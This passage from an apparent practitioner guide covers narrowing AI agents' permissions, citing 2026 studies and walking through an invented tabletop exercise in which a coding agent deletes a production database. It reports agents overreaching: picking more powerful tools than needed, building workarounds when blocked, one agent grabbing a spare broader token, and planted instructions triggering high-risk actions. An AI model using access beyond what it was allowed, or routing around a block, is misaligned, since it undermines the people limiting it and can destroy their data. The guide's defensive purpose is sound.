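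This leaves each organisation to decide which actions are serious enough to need approval. The agencies recommend classifying them by impact, likelihood and reversibility. A tabletop exercise can supply reasonable estimates of impact and reversibility.

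## Deciding which permissions to keep, narrow or remove

Impact and reversibility describe the harm a permission could allow in an incident. The team also needs to know what it would lose by removing the permission. An agent that can't finish its work is of little use, and a developer tired of failed tasks may give it a token with broader access.

### What restrictions cost

In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) measured this loss with a tool called Boundary-Bench. They ran 12 model-harness pairings on the 89 command-line tasks of an existing benchmark, three times each at three levels of restriction. At the open level, the agent had administrator rights, could write to any folder and could contact any address. The middle level removed only the administrator rights. The strictest level also made most of the file system read-only and limited network connections to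 about 205 approved domains. The operating system enforced these limits, and the agents discovered them only when a command failed.

Under the strictest level, every pairing's success rate fell, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and its cost per task rose, by 16.0% to 167.3%. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success but the largest rise in cost, while GPT-5.6 Luna had the smallest rise in cost but lost 18.0 points. A team that tracks only whether tasks get finished could therefore miss a large rise in cost.

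Seven of the 89 tasks were impossible under the strictest level, mostly because their instructions required the agent to write to a protected folder. On the other 82, average success fell from 72.5% to 65.1%, with losses ranging from 2.4 to 13.5 points. The loss of administrator rights alone accounted for 5.6 of the 7.4 points in the average drop. The agents seldom gave up early, and most of the extra failures were runs that ran out of time or ended with a wrong solution.

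The losses were also fairly easy to predict. Before testing any agent, Davidovich and colleagues ran the benchmark's own model solution for each task under the strictest level. Fifty solutions still worked, and agents' success rate on those tasks fell only slightly, from 73.8% to 71.8%. Another 32 tasks needed a rewritten solution, and the success rate on those fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. A company can use the same method by running its existing scripts and written procedures under a proposed limit. Agents are likely to struggle with the tasks whose scripts or procedures break.

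These results measure only how much the restrictions hindered the agents. Davidovich and colleagues did not test whether they prevented any harm, and a company's tasks will differ from the benchmark's.

Tighter limits can also take away permissions that a task needs. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, used invented office tasks to compare two ways of limiting access. Compared with giving an agent every permission, limits based on a department's role cut risk-weighted permissions by 27.9%. Adding a small model that read each task and predicted which permissions it needed raised the reduction to 84.4%. But 21% of the test tasks then lost at least one permission they required, and the 84.4% includes those mistaken removals. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends judging such systems on false denials,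 the burden on users and the attacks they stop, and notes that the field has no agreed criteria.

Narrowing an agent's permissions can also do less visible harm by depriving it of information. Jarmak cites one practitioner's account of a year of internal deployments, in which agents with overly narrow permissions made decisions from a partial view of the system. This is a single self-reported account, but it is plausible, since an agent that can't see which servers are live may conclude that an active one is unused. Jarmak therefore recommends letting an agent that investigates a failed release read the relevant logs and settings even if it isn't allowed to change them.

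### Finding the minimum

The agent's usage logs are the easiest place to start. Most cloud services can report which permissions an account has used, and accounts often hold far more than they use. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a vendor's analysis in which accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and a study that found excess permissions in 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows.

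But an agent may use a permission it doesn't need. Parkinson and colleagues also cite a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios where a tool with fewer privileges would have been enough. Six of the agents chose a more powerful tool in over 30% of cases. Logs are therefore useful for finding unused permissions, but not for establishing that an agent needs the ones it uses.

Finding out whether a task needs a permission requires removing the permission and running the task again. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) automates this for the rule files that repositories supply to coding agents, which an attacker can use to request extra access. A model first turns the requests in a file into separate permissions. The system then runs the task once with all of them and once without each one, always from the same starting files. It calls a permission unnecessary for that task if both versions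 pass the same tests and the removal actually reduced what the agent could do.

Shi and colleagues evaluated Aletheia on only one task, renaming a function without changing its behaviour, and with only one model, GPT-5.5. Aletheia flagged all 314 malicious rule files and three of 85 ordinary ones. On average, checking an ordinary file took 44 seconds and cost $0.22. The attacks presumably involved access unrelated to renaming a function, so they should be easier to catch than a permission that only some of a company's tasks need.

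With *n* permissions, this method takes *n* + 1 runs per task. A company with 20 permissions and ten routine tasks would need 210 runs, all on disposable copies of its systems. It would probably need more, because agents don't succeed every time. If an agent normally completes a task in 70% of runs, one failure after removing a permission is weak evidence that the agent needed it, since 30% of runs fail anyway. Five failures in a row would happen by chance about 0.2% of the time. Shi and colleagues therefore don't treat a failed run as proof that the agent needed the permission.

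The result also applies only to the task tested. In *SkillScope*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied "skills", which are packages of instructions and scripts that people install to extend an agent. One skill makes a report and sends it to an outside address, which is legitimate if the user asked to share the report but excessive if the user wanted a local summary. Wu and colleagues found actions that exceeded the user's task in 6,590 of 68,312 skills. They made those actions conditional on the current task instead of deleting them, because no finite set of tests could cover every future request. This cut excessive actions by 88.56% in their evaluation, and all the legitimate tasks still worked. However, when the action comes from a skill's written instructions, the agent's own model decides whether the condition holds, so the guard is weaker than an access token that lacks the permission.

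### When two permissions overlap

Suppose an agent's workspace holds a deployment token and an old migration token, and either one can delete the production database. Removing only one token leaves the database within the blast radius because the other can still delete it. A team that tests the removal of each token separately will therefore record no improvement for either and may keep both.

The calculation has to cover groups. For a group of permissions *G*, the reduction in blast radius is:

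reduction(G) = resources the agent can change now − resources it can change without G

For either token alone, the reduction is empty. For the two together, it is the production database.

Testing whether an agent needs each permission can mislead in a similar way. In an example from Shi and colleagues, an agent can rename a function with either of two editing tools. The task succeeds when either tool is removed, so each looks unnecessary, but it may fail when both are removed. A team that has only tested removing permissions one at a time therefore doesn't know whether it can remove them all together.

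Testing every group of permissions is impractical, since 20 permissions form 190 pairs and more than a million groups. Starting from the few resources whose loss would do the most damage is easier. For each one, the team uses its permission graph to list every route from the agent to that resource, and chooses one permission to remove from each route. It then reruns the routine tasks with that whole group of permissions removed.

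Some routes run through other people or agents. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* describes an agent that can't read sensitive data but can approve someone else's access to it. If the group reviews permissions one at a time, it may see nothing wrong with the right to approve requests. The group should include in its review any right to approve, assign or create access.

Other permissions are dangerous mainly in combination. If an agent can delete both a database and its last backup, removing either permission leaves the company able to recover. The team can remove whichever one the agent's tasks use less, which will nearly always be the permission to delete backups.

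A team should remove spare tokens with broad permissions before it narrows the token the agent normally uses, because a blocked agent may look for a workaround. In two Boundary-Bench tasks that Davidovich and colleagues examined closely, almost all of the extra cost came from agents building a way around the block, for instance by compiling a tool they couldn't install. Those workarounds were harmless in the sandbox, but in a workspace with spare credentials an agent may use a more powerful token instead, as the agent at PocketOS did.

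### Permissions that change as the agent works

Fixed permissions are a compromise between the needs of different tasks, and two proposals try to avoid it. Under the "elastic" scheme of Parkinson and colleagues, an agent normally has a few baseline permissions. It can temporarily get more within limits set by its owner, and these expire automatically. Each temporary permission draws on a budget that refills slowly. More powerful permissions and repeated requests use more of the budget, and the agent sees how much each request would use before it chooses what to do.

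In their example, an agent asked to fix a failing build gets temporary permission to read the code, finds the fault, gets temporary permission to write, and gives up both permissions when it has finished. It holds write access for six minutes and uses 93 units of its budget. Requesting both permissions for 20 minutes at the start would have used 240 units. A separate limit applies whatever the budget: an agent that has read untrusted text and private data cannot then write to a public place, even after its access to the private data has ended.

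This is a simulation with illustrative numbers, and Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that it is unknown whether real agents would economise. The expiry and the ceiling don't depend on the agent's cooperation, but they only work if every credential the agent can reach comes from the system that issues the loans, because an agent could get around both limits with a token forgotten in a settings file.

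*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) proposes hiding high-risk tools, which it defines as those that move money or have effects that are irreversible or visible to outsiders. The agent can't see or call such a tool until the task requires it and a trusted step, such as a user's confirmation, has authorised it. In tests on simulated services with seven models, planted instructions triggered a high-risk action in 25% of trials under a similar filter that ignored risk, and in none under the proposed method. The agents still completed every task that needed a high-risk tool.

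The 25% reflects the benchmark's design, in which a quarter of the test tasks contained a dangerous shortcut, so it is weak evidence of how often attacks would succeed elsewhere. The zero is more informative because an agent can't call a tool that the system doesn't offer. That result holds only if an attacker can't forge the authorisation, and Iyer and Babu don't claim to prevent misuse after a genuine authorisation. Hiding a "delete database" tool would also do little to restrict a coding agent that has a general shell and a token that permits the deletion.

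Both proposals offer something between keeping a permission and removing it. The team still has to decide which permissions deserve that treatment.

### A rule for deciding

Ideally, a team would compare the expected harm from each permission with the work it makes possible. That would require the probability of an incident, which neither benchmarks nor public cases can supply. The rule proposed here avoids it by recording three things for each permission, or for each group where permissions overlap:

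- **Change in blast radius:** which resources the agent could no longer change without it.
- **Change in recovery time:** how much sooner the company would recover from the worst deletion still possible.
- **Use:** the share of real tasks in the logs that used it.

The estimate of blast radius comes from the permission graph, recovery time from the exercise and any restore drills, and how often agents use each permission from the logs. The team should agree on its thresholds beforehand. It might call a permission dangerous if removing it would protect a production system or the last usable copy of some data, or would bring recovery time back within the company's objective. It might call a permission frequently used if at least one task in 20 uses it.

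| Use in real tasks | Dangerous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| None | Remove it now | Remove it at the next routine review |
| Rare | Grant it for a limited time, or leave the action to a person | Remove it or leave it, whichever is less work |
| Frequent | Keep it, but make its effects reversible | Keep it, without approval prompts |

The easiest decision is to remove a dangerous permission that the agent doesn't use. If the agent turns out to need it, a task fails and somebody grants it again, which might take an hour.

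If an agent rarely uses a dangerous permission, the company can grant it for a limited time when the action could be undone, and involve a person when it couldn't. Parkinson and colleagues recommend forbidding authority whose misuse can't be undone, or requiring approval for each use. A one-hour token is suitable for changing tables in staging, but deleting a production volume is better left to a person who has checked the backups.

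Permissions that are both dangerous and often used take the most work. An agent that deletes temporary storage all day can't wait for a person to approve each deletion. The team can instead let it delete only storage with a certain label, add a delay before deletion becomes permanent, and keep a copy out of the agent's reach. The team should then estimate the recovery time again, because the permission may now count as harmless. Some effects can't be reversed, such as an email to a customer or a published package. In these cases, the agent can prepare the email or package, and a separate service can send or publish it after a delay in which someone can cancel.

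### Objections to the rule

An exercise follows one scenario, which is a narrow basis for removing any permission. This limitation affects the blast radius estimate least, and for recovery time the team can use the longest estimate from at least two versions of the scenario with different times of discovery. The team should never use the scenario's task to decide whether a permission is needed. The help-page correction in the earlier example needs no database access, but that is no reason to remove it from an agent that also runs migrations.

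Hindsight bias is harder to correct. After a week of reading about PocketOS, participants will probably want to restrict the deletion of storage volumes, and may overlook a database command that could do the same damage. As a precaution, they can fill in the blast radius and use columns before the facilitator reveals the scenario. The scenario can then affect their estimates of recovery time, but not which permissions they list.

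Logs can also miss a rare but legitimate need. If one task in 500 needs a permission, a log of 300 tasks has about a 55% chance of never showing it (0.998³⁰⁰). No uses in 300 tasks is consistent with a true rate as high as about 1%. A log from April to June also can't contain a job that runs only in December. The team should ask the people who do the work which tasks happen only once a year, and write down who can restore a removed permission and how quickly.

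A trial period helps with the less urgent cases. Noyan describes an "observe-only" mode, in which the system records what it would have blocked but lets the task continue. A few weeks of this would reveal many of the false denials before they interrupted anyone. But the agent keeps the permission during the trial, so this is a poor choice for permissions that could do serious damage, such as an unused right to delete the last backup.

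Practitioners perhaps worry most that removed permissions will return. One person restores a permission to meet a deadline, another copies an old token, and each decision looks reasonable by itself. Parkinson and colleagues suggest regular audits to propose removing baseline permissions nobody has used and adding those that agents repeatedly borrow. They require the owner's approval for additions, because frequent use shows that a permission is useful but not that it is safe to hold permanently. A simpler approach is to give every restored permission an expiry date, so that the agent loses it automatically unless someone renews it.

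The rule is still imprecise, so two teams could reasonably choose different thresholds and reach different decisions about the same token. But the written record lets someone who disagrees with a decision see whether the dispute is about danger, recovery or use.

### Checking that a change worked

The tester should use the agent's own account to try the forbidden action on a disposable copy with the same permissions as the original. The tester should also try an action that the agent still needs, because an expired or mistyped token will also produce a refusal. Both attempts should come from the machine or container where the agent normally runs.

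The two results together indicate what the change did.

| Forbidden action | Required action | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | Works | The change did what the team intended |
| Refused | Refused | The token is broken, or the new limit is too tight |
| Works | Works | The change had no effect, or the agent has another route |
| Works | Refused | The team removed the wrong permission |

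The third result is an example of the two-token problem. To find such routes, the tester should also try to get around the limit. Davidovich and colleagues did this in Boundary-Bench, where they attempted each forbidden operation (direct checks), tried to evade the limits through nested shells or unusual network ports (adversarial checks), and confirmed that permitted operations still worked (enablement checks). A company could also search the workspace for older tokens. It should repeat the forbidden action an hour or so later, since some services still accept a cached credential for a while after it is revoked.

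The required action should be a whole task, because one command can succeed and a later step still fail. In one Boundary-Bench task, agents under the strictest level installed a statistics package in their own folder and nearly always calculated the right answer. A tester who checked only the calculation would have approved the change, but every run failed because a new session couldn't find the package.

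A task can also be recorded as failed because the test is wrong. In another task, agents built a working database program in the folder they were allowed to use, but the benchmark's test checked only the usual system location. The recorded success rate rose from 0% to 80.6% once the test accepted the permitted folder. The team should therefore confirm that a recorded failure is real before restoring a permission.

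Davidovich and colleagues repeated their checks before each run and discarded the sandbox if a required one failed. A team could likewise check its two or three most dangerous permissions at the start of each agent session. If someone had restored one since the last session, the agent wouldn't start until a person had looked at it.

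## A complete exercise worked through with numbers

Wrenbury, a company that sells appointment software to veterinary clinics, is invented, as are all its figures below. A real company would use the same method with its own figures throughout.

Wrenbury has 40 developers, who share one coding agent account with two tokens. The repository token can write to all 60 of the company's repositories. The cloud token is meant for staging, but the provider also accepts it in production. The production database holds 900 GB, and the cloud service saves a snapshot of it every four hours in the same cloud account. Wrenbury's only independent backup is a copy of the database made every night at 02:00 to a separate account that neither token can open. The clinics are open from 08:00 to 18:00, and management has set a recovery time objective of eight hours.

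### Preparation

The facilitator started preparing four weeks before the exercise. Grance and colleagues advise at least one month for a simple exercise. *The ENISA Cybersecurity Exercise Methodology* (Zacharis, Sarri and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the EU's cybersecurity agency, gives four to eight weeks for a tabletop in its table of exercise types, but at least six months for any discussion-based exercise in the sentence introducing that table. The guide is mainly for national and sector-wide exercises, so a company of this size can reasonably use the shorter figure.

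In the first week, the platform owner and the holder of the cloud credentials inventoried the agent's access by searching its workspace for credentials and looking up each token's rights with the provider. The "staging" token could delete databases and snapshots in production. They also found that one of the 60 repositories contained the files that define the company's servers and databases, and that merges there didn't require review. The agent could therefore also reach production through the deployment pipeline.

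The credential holder wanted to replace the cloud token immediately, but the pipeline depended on it. As a stopgap, she turned on deletion protection for the production database that afternoon. The token still had permission to turn the protection off, but a single mistaken command could no longer delete the database. The exercise used the permissions as they had been that morning, so nobody had to leave a known hole open to keep the scenario realistic.

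The platform owner also counted how often the agent had used each permission. The logs covered 1,200 tasks over 90 days, from October to December.

Two days before the exercise, each of the six players privately sent the evaluator two answers. The first was an estimate of how long the clinics would have to wait for a working service with checked data if the production database disappeared. The players wrote 2, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 10 hours, and the group took the median, four hours, as its first guess. The 10-hour estimate came from the head of support, who remembered how long the checks had taken after an earlier migration.

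For the second answer, players had to list everything the cloud token could delete. Four wrote "staging only", and the other two had made the inventory.

Wrenbury's managing director did not take part. Grance and colleagues recommend that senior managers and operational staff first hold separate exercises, then a joint one. Holding a separate exercise also meant that nobody at Wrenbury felt obliged to agree with the director's estimate.

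### The timetable and the injects

Two hours is short for a tabletop exercise. Grance and colleagues give a range of two to eight hours, while *Tabletop exercises in cybersecurity* (2025), a practitioner's guide, suggests 1.5 to 4 hours, followed by a debriefing of 20 to 30 minutes. Much less time would probably be too little. Vykopal and colleagues cite six ransomware exercises of 20 to 70 minutes, which the 90 participants found valuable but too short. Wrenbury could manage in two hours because the players had already done the inventory and the private estimates.

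The facilitator kept the following story from the players. At 15:00 the agent was resetting the staging database to fix a failing test. A developer had copied a settings file from another project, and the file contained the address of the production database. The agent told the cloud service to delete the database and its snapshots, then created an empty database with the same name. The clinics' software kept running and displayed empty diaries. None of Wrenbury's alerts went off, because every request had succeeded.

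| Exercise time | Scenario time | News for the players | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | | Briefing and ground rules | |
| 10:10 | 15:20 | **1.** A clinic phones to say that its diary is empty and its waiting room is full. | What do you check first, and who else needs to know? |
| 10:25 | 15:25 | **2.** The agent's last message reads "Staging database reset. Sign-in test passes." | How would you find out whether this is true? |
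| 10:40 | 15:40 | **3.** The provider's log shows that the agent's token deleted the production database and its snapshots at 15:00. The same token has also opened a reporting account that nobody has mentioned. | What else can the token open, and what stops working if you revoke it? |
| 10:55 | 17:00 | **4.** The only person who can open the backup account is on leave and isn't answering the phone. | Who else could get in, and how long would it take? |
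| 11:10 | 19:00 | **5.** The backup account is open. The newest copy is from 02:00. | How long will the restoration take, and where could you find the records made since then? |
| 11:25 | 21:00 | **6.** The restored database is running. A clinic asks whether it can rely on tomorrow's appointments. | What do you have to check before you answer? |
| 11:35 | | Debriefing until 12:00 | |

From the third inject onwards, whenever the players agreed how long a step would take, the facilitator moved the scenario clock forward by that amount.

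The players received only three sentences of background. Grance and colleagues warn that participants given a long, detailed scenario often spend more time picking it apart than working on the objectives.

The facilitator's notes were longer. For each inject, they listed the action the players should take, as Zacharis and colleagues suggest, so that the evaluator knew what to look for. They also covered what to do if nobody took that action. Vykopal and colleagues found that designers often forget to plan for this, and that an exercise can stall because participants miss a step the designer considered obvious. In this exercise, the players were supposed to ask for the provider's log after the second inject. If they hadn't, the log would have arrived at 10:40 anyway, and the evaluator would have recorded that nobody asked.

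### What the players decided

After the first inject, the platform owner assumed that a recent release had broken the diary screen and wanted to roll the release back. The guess was reasonable, but the rollback would have wasted time. The head of support asked whether other clinics had the same problem, and the facilitator said they all did.

The agent's message in the second inject briefly misled the players because the test had passed. The settings file pointed to the new, empty production database, so the test ran against that. Jarmak notes that an agent can accurately report success based on the information it has and still be wrong about the system. The platform owner asked for the provider's log at 10:35.

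The developer then suggested rewinding the agent's session. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) collects 128 public reports of people using the recovery features of coding harnesses and similar software in real work. Of these, 19 described a full recovery, 54 a partial one and 45 a failure. Most of the reports rest on GitHub issues, which people tend to file when something breaks, so these figures are not failure rates. None of the 38 products covered offered a general way to reverse changes an agent had already made to an outside system, so a rewind would not have restored the database.

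Logs had better results in the same collection. Of the 25 reports about logs, seven described a full recovery and none described a complete failure, because a saved record let people work out what had happened and repair the damage. Wrenbury's players therefore stopped the agent but kept its workspace and session log. They also kept the empty database, since some clinics had already entered new bookings in it.

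Revoking the cloud token took longer than the players expected. They knew that the pipeline used it, but they learned from the third inject that it also gave access to the reporting account, which produced the clinics' monthly invoices. A contractor had set up that account two years earlier. The players allowed 40 minutes to find out what else would stop working, warn the people affected and revoke the token. The legal adviser asked why they didn't revoke it first and repair the invoices later. Nobody had a good answer, and the evaluator wrote the question down.

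For the fourth inject, the facilitator asked the backup owner to stop speaking. Until then, the others had turned to her with every question about backup copies. The credential holder eventually remembered a recovery key in a safe at the company's other office, 50 minutes away by car. The players estimated that reaching the backup would take two hours, with 20 minutes to find someone who knew the combination and 100 minutes for the round trip.

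### Adding up the recovery time

The evaluator recorded where each figure came from, as well as the figure itself.

| Stage | Time | Finished at | Where the figure came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the loss | 20 minutes | 15:20 | Support records from an earlier outage |
| Revoke the tokens | 40 minutes | 16:00 | Guess |
| Assess the damage | 1 hour | 17:00 | Guess |
| Reach the backup | 2 hours | 19:00 | Driving time, plus a guess |
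| Restore the database | 2 hours | 21:00 | Calculation |
| Verify the data | 1.5 hours | 22:30 | Records from the last migration |
| **Total** | **7.5 hours** | | |

The calculation for the restore stage used the speed of the network connection, 125 MB per second:

900,000 MB / 125 MB per second = 7,200 seconds = 2 hours

The total was nearly twice the first guess of four hours, but within the eight-hour objective. In the debriefing, most players said they had thought only about restoring and checking the data, which make up 3.5 of the 7.5 hours. They had allowed almost no time for the four earlier stages.

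The head of support also pointed out that somebody could have saved an hour by leaving for the safe at 16:00, while the others were still assessing the damage. The evaluator noted the idea but didn't change the total, because nobody had suggested it during the scenario.

The newest usable copy was from 02:00 and the deletion happened at 15:00, so Wrenbury lost 13 hours of records. The clinics had been open for seven of those hours, at 1,200 changes an hour, so about 8,400 bookings, cancellations and notes would have to be recovered. The players thought they could restore about 6,300 of these from confirmation messages held by another provider. Re-entering the other 2,100 at two minutes each would take 70 hours of work, so the records would not be complete for several days after the service returned.

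The loss could be more than 13 hours. The nightly backup takes about two hours to copy, so until 04:00 the newest complete copy is the one from the night before. A deletion just before 04:00 would mean losing almost 26 hours of records.

The facilitator then asked the players to move the deletion to 18:00. They would finish assessing the damage at 20:00, but the other office is locked from 19:00 to 08:00. Fetching the backup, including the drive back, would take 13 hours instead of two. The total would rise to 18.5 hours, and the clinics would have no diary until 12:30 the next day.

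### The restore drill

The restore stage was the obvious one to measure, since the players had calculated it and never tried it. Two weeks after the exercise, an engineer restored the independent backup to a new server with no connection to the clinics. The copying took two hours, as predicted. The database then spent another hour and a half rebuilding its indexes, the lookup structures that make searches fast, before it could answer queries. The restore stage had taken 3.5 hours, not two:

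20 minutes + 40 minutes + 1 hour + 2 hours + 3.5 hours + 1.5 hours = 9 hours

The new total is an hour over Wrenbury's objective. In the 18:00 version it is 20 hours.

The players had estimated the transfer speed correctly but left out a step. Inviting more people to the exercise would probably not have helped, because nobody at Wrenbury had restored a database of this size before. One drill is limited evidence, and the next restoration could easily take longer.

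Wrenbury had two obvious ways to get back under eight hours. It could pay for a faster server, which might shorten the index rebuild by an unknown amount. Or it could give a second person a key to the backup account, which would cut the time to reach the backup from two hours to perhaps 15 minutes. That would reduce the total to 7.25 hours at almost no cost, and recovery would no longer depend on the other office's opening hours.

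### Permissions before and after

The team then applied the decision rule to the agent's permissions, using the thresholds given earlier for danger and frequency of use.

| Permission before | Tasks that used it, out of 1,200 | Decision | Permission after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change and delete databases in production | 0 | Dangerous and unused, so remove it | The cloud token works only in staging |
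| Delete snapshots | 0 | Dangerous and unused, so remove it | No right to delete snapshots in any account |
| Change data in the reporting account | 0 | Dangerous and unused, so remove it | No access |
| Write to 57 other repositories | 0 | Dangerous as a group, because one of them controls the infrastructure | Read only, with a one-day exception each July |
| Write to three repositories | 1,104 | Harmless and frequent, so keep it | Unchanged, without approval prompts |
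| Reset the staging database | 84 | Harmless and frequent, so keep it | Unchanged |

Writing to the three repositories counts as harmless because a colleague has to review every merge there before it can reach production.

The team has to change the first and fourth rows together. If it narrowed only the cloud token, the agent could still delete the production database by editing the infrastructure files. If it narrowed only the repository token, the agent could still delete the database with the cloud token. Either change alone would leave the recovery time at nine hours for a deletion at 15:00 and 20 hours for one at 18:00.

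A staging-only token can't delete production snapshots, but the team kept the second row as a separate rule in case somebody in a hurry restores the wider token. In the 15:00 scenario, this rule alone would have saved the 12:00 snapshot. Wrenbury would have lost three hours of records instead of 13, and nobody would have had to drive to the safe.

A developer pointed out the need for the July exception. The agent updates a licence file in every repository once a year, in July, so the log from October to December didn't include it. For one day each July, the agent will be able to write to the other repositories except the one with the infrastructure files, where a person will make the change. For the permissions with no known yearly use, zero uses in 1,200 tasks is still consistent with a true rate of about one in 400, so the platform owner wrote down who can restore each permission and how.

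*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) goes further, advising developers of agents to attach permissions to the current task instead of to a lasting identity. An agent fixing a bug in one repository then could not write to the other two. Wrenbury has no system for issuing a token per task, and decided that the extra protection did not justify building one because a colleague already reviews every merge. A company with weaker review might decide otherwise.

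### The first inject again

Zacharis and colleagues recommend replaying an exercise after making corrections to see whether they work. A first replay on paper can take ten minutes. The agent has the same task, reads the same wrong address and sends the same request to delete the production database at 15:00. This time the cloud service rejects it because the new token has no rights in production.

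No clinic calls in at 15:20, and the first inject is instead an alert to the on-call engineer that the agent tried to delete the production database. The table compares the two versions using the 0-to-10 harm scale described earlier.

| | Old permissions | New permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Result of the request | Production database and snapshots deleted | Refused |
| First news | A phone call after 20 minutes | An alert within about five minutes |
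| What the agent can change | 60 repositories, the staging, production and reporting databases, and the production snapshots | Three repositories and the staging database |
| Highest harm score | 8 | 2 |
| Recovery from the worst deletion the agent could make at 15:00 | 9 hours | Less than an hour, by the players' guess |
| Customer records lost | 13 hours | None |

The facilitator then asked what the agent would do after the refusal. It might report the error, or it might look for another token, as the agent at PocketOS did. Any of the 40 developers could have a copy of the old cloud token in a settings file, so besides giving the agent a new token, Wrenbury has to revoke the old one at the provider, which disables every copy. Noyan argues that an agent can't misuse a credential that nobody issued, however capable it becomes. The same is true of a revoked token once services stop accepting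 it.

The nine-hour estimate still matters under the new permissions, because an administrator could delete the production database by mistake, and so could a faulty script running with an administrator's rights. The second key to the backup account would help in those cases too.

### The after-action report

The debriefing began with the three questions in CISA's *Facilitator / Evaluator Handbook* (2020): whether the exercise met its objectives, what went well, and what the major gaps were. The group spent the last ten minutes naming an owner for each gap, and met again after the drill to set the dates. Zacharis and colleagues call such a later meeting a "coldwash" and recommend it because people have had time to think by then.

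> **After-action report: deletion of the production database**
>
> The exercise took place on 12 January 2027 and the restore drill on 26 January. This report is dated 28 January. The players first estimated a recovery time of 4 hours. The estimate rose to 7.5 hours after the exercise and 9 hours after the drill, which exceeds the objective of 8 hours. In this scenario, 13 hours of records would be lost, and at worst almost 26 hours.

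| Finding | Correction | Owner | Date | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has to review merges in the infrastructure repository | Require a second person's approval | Platform owner | 29 January | A merge without approval fails |
| The cloud token works in production and reporting, and can delete snapshots | Issue a staging-only token without that right, and revoke the old one | Cloud credential holder | 5 February | From the agent's machine, the new token resets staging but can't delete a disposable database in production or a disposable snapshot. The old token fails everywhere. |
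| The agent can write to 60 repositories | Limit write access to three | Platform owner | 5 February | The agent completes a routine task, and the service refuses a push to a fourth repository |
| Only one person can open the backup account | Give a second person a separate key | Backup owner | 12 February | The second person opens the account alone within 15 minutes |
| A valid deletion sets off no alert | Alert the engineer on call to every deletion or attempted deletion in production | Platform owner | 19 February | An administrator deletes a disposable database, and the alert arrives within five minutes |
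| The restoration takes 3.5 hours | Repeat the drill with the second keyholder | Backup owner | 23 March | Reaching, restoring and verifying the backup takes no more than 6 hours |

The six-hour limit in the last row is the eight-hour objective minus the two hours the players allowed for noticing the loss, revoking the tokens and assessing the damage.

Until Wrenbury makes these corrections, the report describes a working way to delete its production database. Zacharis and colleagues suggest labelling such reports by how widely people may share them, with details in the internal version and a summary in any public one. Wrenbury kept the full report inside the company and sent the clinics a paragraph on how long an outage might last, with advice to print the next day's appointments each evening.

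### When to repeat the exercise

Most changes call for repeating only part of the exercise.

| Event | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| A new model or harness | The routine tasks under the current limits, and the replay of the first inject |
| A new tool, token or role, or a change to an existing one | The access inventory and the refusal tests |
| A keyholder leaves or changes jobs | The fourth inject, and a timed opening of the backup account |
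| The database grows past 1,050 GB, or the backup moves | The restore drill |
| A real incident or a near miss | The whole exercise, with a scenario based on what happened |
| A year without any of these | The whole exercise, with a different cause and time of day |

Switching to a new model doesn't change what a token can delete, but the new model may respond differently when a service refuses a request. In tests by Davidovich and colleagues, models varied widely in how well they coped with tighter limits. Permissions that suited the old model could therefore make the new one fail more often, and developers might respond by issuing tokens with broader permissions.

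Jarmak recommends repeating the refusal tests after any change to a role, a permission's scope, a tool's connection point or the services that can act for the agent. At Wrenbury these tests would take less than an hour, so the platform owner could run them on the day of the change.

The limit of 1,050 GB comes from the recovery estimate. With a second keyholder, the estimated total is 7.25 hours, which leaves 45 minutes to spare. If the restore time grows in proportion to the database, it will use up those 45 minutes at about 1,090 GB. Setting the limit below that size gives Wrenbury time to act.

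The yearly repeat is a backstop, since a year is long enough for people to change jobs and for a contractor to set up another account that nobody remembers. Grance and colleagues mention a rule that US federal agencies must exercise or test their contingency plans at least annually, though it doesn't apply to Wrenbury.
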